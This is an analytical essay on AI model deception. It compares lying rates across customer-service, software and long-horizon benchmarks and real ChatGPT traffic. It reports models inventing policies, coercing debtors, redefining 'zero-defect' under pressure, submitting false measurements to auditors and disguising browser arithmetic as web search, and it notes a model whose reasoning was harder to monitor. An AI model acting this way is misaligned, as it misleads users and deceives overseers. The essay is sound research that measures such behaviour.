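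The domain has a clearer effect on the kind of lie. Across both lying conditions combined, agents invented or misstated a policy in 82–96% of lies outside debt collection. In debt collection, they relied more on coercion (86%) and false facts (63%). Agents handling security deposits or vehicle recalls also usually left out something the customer needed to know.

### When the prompt orders a lie

Lies are less concentrated in a few models when the prompt orders them. Thirteen of the 18 models then lied to low-trust customers in more than 80% of cases, and the top four models' share of all lies fell from 44% to 31%. MiniMax M2.7's lying rate rose from 3% under incentives to 83% under orders, so it would be grouped with Claude if tested only on incentives and with DeepSeek if tested only on obedience.

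Both sets of rates are limited by the neutral question, which covers only what the company owes. An agent might admit that a refund is due but invent a processing fee, and the test would count this as a lie without having checked what the model knew about fees. In about a third of the incentive-only lies, the agent did tell the customer at some point about the option they were owed. Counting only conversations where the agent never mentioned that option lowers the average rate for 15 models from 21.9% to 14.7%. The ranking of the models stays much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

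The judge, GPT-5.1, is another possible source of error, since it may catch one model's lies more easily than another's. It comes from OpenAI and found no incentive-only lies by either OpenAI model. When other judges re-graded conversations from three models, lying rates changed by 3 to 7 points on average and by up to 20 in a single combination of model, condition and trust. Those three models were all open-weight (their developers publish the weights), so the check can't show whether GPT-5.1 is lenient towards OpenAI models. Such leniency can't explain the whole low group, though, because Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 come from other companies and also scored zero.

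### Changing the situation

*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in October, varied the situation more systematically. It has 720 requests, half in Chinese and half in English, covering six stages of software development from requirements to maintenance.

In half of the requests, the user asks for something impossible, such as proof that a system has no defects after a few days of testing, but doesn't ask for deception. A response counts as deceptive if the problem appears in the model's written reasoning but the answer still presents the goal as achievable. In the other half, the user openly asks for help in misleading someone, for example by reporting that a failed deployment succeeded. Deceptive responses here are close to instructed lies, although the count also includes concealment and slanted wording. Every request has a neutral version, one that offers a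 reward and one that adds pressure, such as a penalty for failure.

Deception on the impossible requests ranged from 43% at the coding stage to 65% in system design. It varied far more across the seven models, from an average of 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 96% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Incentives raised the overall rate from 50% in the neutral version to 56% with a reward and 68% under pressure. When the user had openly asked for deception, incentives made almost no difference, and the rate stayed between 63% and 65%.

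Across seven models and three versions of the impossible requests, differences between models account for 89.5% of the variance in deception rates, the incentive for 4.8% and the interaction between the two for 5.7%. Most of the change within models comes from GPT-5.5, which deceived in 2.5% of neutral requests, 5.8% of those with a reward and 55% of those with pressure. The incentive's share of the variance is small because the other models changed much less, but incentives matter a great deal to anyone using GPT-5.5.

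The higher rate can include answers that are misleading but less clearly lies than a made-up test result. In one case, a user with three working days and 20 test accounts wanted proof that an approval system had no defects. In the neutral version, GPT-5.5 replied that the tests couldn't prove this. Under pressure, it redefined "zero-defect launch" as a release with no open blocking defects within the current tests and concluded that the system qualified, without making clear that it had changed the standard.

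Liu and colleagues used a model judge, Kimi K2.6, whose labels matched human labels on 94 of 100 responses. Kimi K2.6 also judged its own answers, and it labeled 80% of those to neutral impossible requests as deceptive, so its grading of them was evidently not very lenient.

Six models took both tests. The table compares their incentive-only rates with low-trust customers to their rates on impossible software requests.

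| Model | Customer service | Software, neutral | Software, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 2.5% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 62.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 32.8% | 35.8% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35.9% | 90.8% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.1% | 74.2% | 95.8% |

The tests define deception differently and use different judges, so their deception rates aren't directly comparable, but the models' rankings are more informative. Gemini and DeepSeek lied often in both settings, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever did. GLM-5.2 looked as honest as any model in customer service but deceived in most of the software requests, so a company that chose it based on the customer service results could badly misjudge how it would handle software requests.

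### Longer work and stronger goals

Both tests use short exchanges. In *LH-Deception*, an agent works through 14 connected tasks for a start-up, from market research to a launch plan, and a simulated supervisor comments on each attempt. Random events, such as part of a survey going missing or investors threatening to withdraw funding, make the work harder. Afterwards, an auditor reads the whole history and labels each interaction.

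The share of interactions flagged ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for the March version of DeepSeek V3, with the other nine models spread fairly evenly in between. The top four models produced 54% of the flagged interactions, compared with 36% if all 11 had produced the same number. These rates include concealment and evasion, and the test doesn't first check what the model knows, so some of the falsehoods may be mistakes.

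In the two models tested at different levels of pressure, DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o, deception rose as events went from low to high pressure. At the most extreme level, GPT-4o deceived less, and it often responded to the event by stating that it should be honest and reliable. More pressure doesn't always lead to more lies, perhaps because an extreme situation can trigger behavior learned in safety training.

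Lies also tended to follow one another within a project. In one run, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the round it was citing. It kept getting the citations wrong, even after claiming to have "internalized" the requirement. *LH-Deception* calls such sequences chains of deception, and they resemble the bursts in which people sometimes lie. An auditor who sees only the step after an event will miss some of these chains. Auditors with the full history flagged 7.1% more deception.

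The wording of a prompt can affect how often a model deceives, even when the prompt doesn't mention lying. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, evaluated GPT-5 before its release and found that it sometimes submitted false measurements to auditors to avoid regulatory trouble. The model deceived substantially more often when the system prompt included "Your only goal is X; nothing else matters" than when it simply stated the goal. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* cites earlier studies in which models deceived without being told to. A GPT-4 trading agent concealed insider trading, and a simulated company assistant lied to users and auditors.

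### A lie that arrived with one version

Those situations are artificial, but calculator hacking happened in real use. In calculator hacking, a model does arithmetic in its browser and presents it as a web search. Williams and colleagues classify this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn reward in training without doing what its developers wanted. Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, and they know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT conversations across the four GPT-5 releases they studied.

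Calculator hacking made up only 1.2% of the flags for deception or overclaiming that OpenAI's graders gave GPT-5.2, and 3.2% of those they gave GPT-5.4. The graders track seven such categories, which together produced 909 flags per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 1,113 for GPT-5.4, though one response can receive several flags. The four most common categories, led by stating things that the model's reasoning indicates are untrue, accounted for more than 90% of the flags for both models.

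A lie can be rare overall and still common in one situation. GPT-5.4 did this in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses. If, say, one request in 1,000 called for arithmetic with the browser available, the behaviour would occur in about 35% of those requests. How often a user encountered it would then depend on how often they gave the model such tasks.

The same dependence on the situation may explain why OpenAI forecast the rate so badly. Before checking real traffic, it replayed old conversations using GPT-5.4 and found a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, about a sixth of GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0. The rate in real use was 35.2, about three times GPT-5.2's. Williams and colleagues mostly blame differences between the replay and the real product. That would make sense for a lie about a tool, because a replay that handles the tool differently may remove the opportunity to lie about it.

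According to a test they ran afterwards, their automated audit would have found the behaviour before GPT-5.1's release. They point out that this is one fairly common behaviour, so the test is weak evidence of whether the audit would find a rarer one.

### How use changes the shares

The top shares calculated so far assume that people use every model equally. In practice, a few models may handle most of the conversations, and the share of lies each one tells depends on its traffic. For model i,

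lies told = uᵢ × tᵢ × pᵢ

where uᵢ is the number of requests it handles, tᵢ is the share of them that tempt it to lie, and pᵢ is how often it lies when tempted. (This ignores lies told without temptation.)

A model's share of all lies depends on how many requests it handles as well as how often it lies. Suppose one model handles 10% of all requests and lies in 30% of them, while the others handle 90% and lie in 1%. Per 100 requests, the first model tells 0.10 × 30, or 3 lies, and the others tell 0.90 × 1, or 0.9, so the first tells 77% of the lies. If it handled only 1% of requests and still lied in 30% of them, its share would fall to 23%.

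Heavy use can also make a fairly honest model one of the main sources of lies. A model that lies in 0.3% of 100 million responses tells 300,000 lies, the same number as one that lies in 30% of 1 million responses. A ranking by lying rate would still place the second model far above the first.

In KnownLieBench, the seven models with the lowest incentive-only rates average 2%, and the other eleven average 38%. If all eighteen models were used equally, the eleven would tell 97% of the lies. If the seven handled 90% of the cases, the eleven would still tell 68%. That comparison would describe real customer service only if companies also gave both groups an incentive to lie in the same share of cases, and nobody has published the figures needed to check this.

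### How far the comparison with people holds

A prolific human liar can have only so many conversations a day, but one model can run as thousands of copies at once. The copies have the same weights, so they tend to lie in the same situations. KnownLieBench repeated the instructed condition for three models and found exactly the same lying rate in 22 of 24 combinations of model and domain. In MASK, GPT-4o similarly lied repeatedly on some prompts and seldom or never on others. While a person's unusual lie affects only the few people who hear it, a new model version that tells an unusual lie brings it to all of its users on the day of release, as GPT-5.1 did with calculator hacking.

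A panel of models isn't a random sample of a population. KnownLieBench includes two DeepSeek models, and both are in its top four. Adding a third close relative would probably raise the number of frequent liars but add little new information. The "top 5%" of models therefore depends on which ones the researchers chose to test, whereas for people it describes a share of the adults in a country.

Models' habits can also change faster than people's. The 91-day study of students found stable differences between people, and a model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt might be even steadier, but developers can change the weights at any time. In KnownLieBench's training experiments, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B for honesty significantly reduced its incentive-only lying, while training it towards outcomes that favoured the company did not significantly increase it.

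Changing the prompt is even easier, and it can reduce deception. Liu and colleagues added a reminder to be honest, with permission to refuse unreasonable requests, to the prompts of four models. The models' average deception rate on impossible software requests fell from 63% to 18%. Qwen3.7 Max fell to 5%, which would place it close to Claude Opus 4.8. The reminder was less effective when users openly asked for deception. The average fell from 79% to 40%, but Kimi K2.6 still complied with 83% of such requests. So for lies that nobody has asked for, a model version with its prompt is probably a better equivalent of a person than the version alone.

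The choice of test cases also affects the top share as well as the rates. No model can stand out when a test tempts almost all of them to lie, but if only the least honest models give in, they will seem to tell nearly all the lies. On neutral impossible requests in SWE-DeceptionBench, the top three of the seven models told 70% of the lies. Under pressure their share fell to 61%, even though all three lied in more cases.

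OpenAI's system cards report results for disallowed content, such as hate and sexual material, on prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues looked at categories where the rate of such content in real use changed by at least half between models. Results on the system-card prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, about what chance would give, while replays of ordinary conversations predicted it in 12. If the same is true of lying, a model that lies less on a benchmark designed to elicit lies may not lie less to its users.

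### Whether more capable models lie less

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are among the most capable models in these tests and had some of the lowest rates of lying, which might suggest that models lie less as they become more capable. OpenAI's releases give some support to this, since Apollo Research found that GPT-5 deceived less often than o3.

In MASK, by contrast, models trained with more computing power tended to score lower on honesty, although part of that came from small models that had no belief to contradict. KnownLieBench, which largely avoids this problem by counting only cases where the model has just given the right answer, found mixed results. Averaged over the three levels of trust, incentive-only lying was lower in the larger of two Llama models (29%, compared with 48%) but higher in the newer of two DeepSeek models (53%, compared with 42%). Gemini 3.5 Flash lied in 37.5% of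 cases and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash in 12.5%. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, did as well as GPT-5.5.

In that test, the developer seems to predict a model's lying better than its capability does. Both Anthropic models and both OpenAI models lied in less than 2% of cases, while both DeepSeek models lied in more than 40%. This would make sense if honesty depended on what developers reward in training. But the developer isn't always a dependable guide. In *LH-Deception*, the auditor flagged 76% of interactions with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, compared with 31% for the company's o4-mini.

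More capable models may also be better at hiding lies. GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour less than half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its reasoning was harder to monitor, so some of the drop may reflect misbehaviour that went undetected.

People tend to give more capable models harder work and less supervision, which may put them more often in situations that encourage lying. If a new model lies half as often in these situations but faces them three times as often, its overall lying rate rises by 50%.
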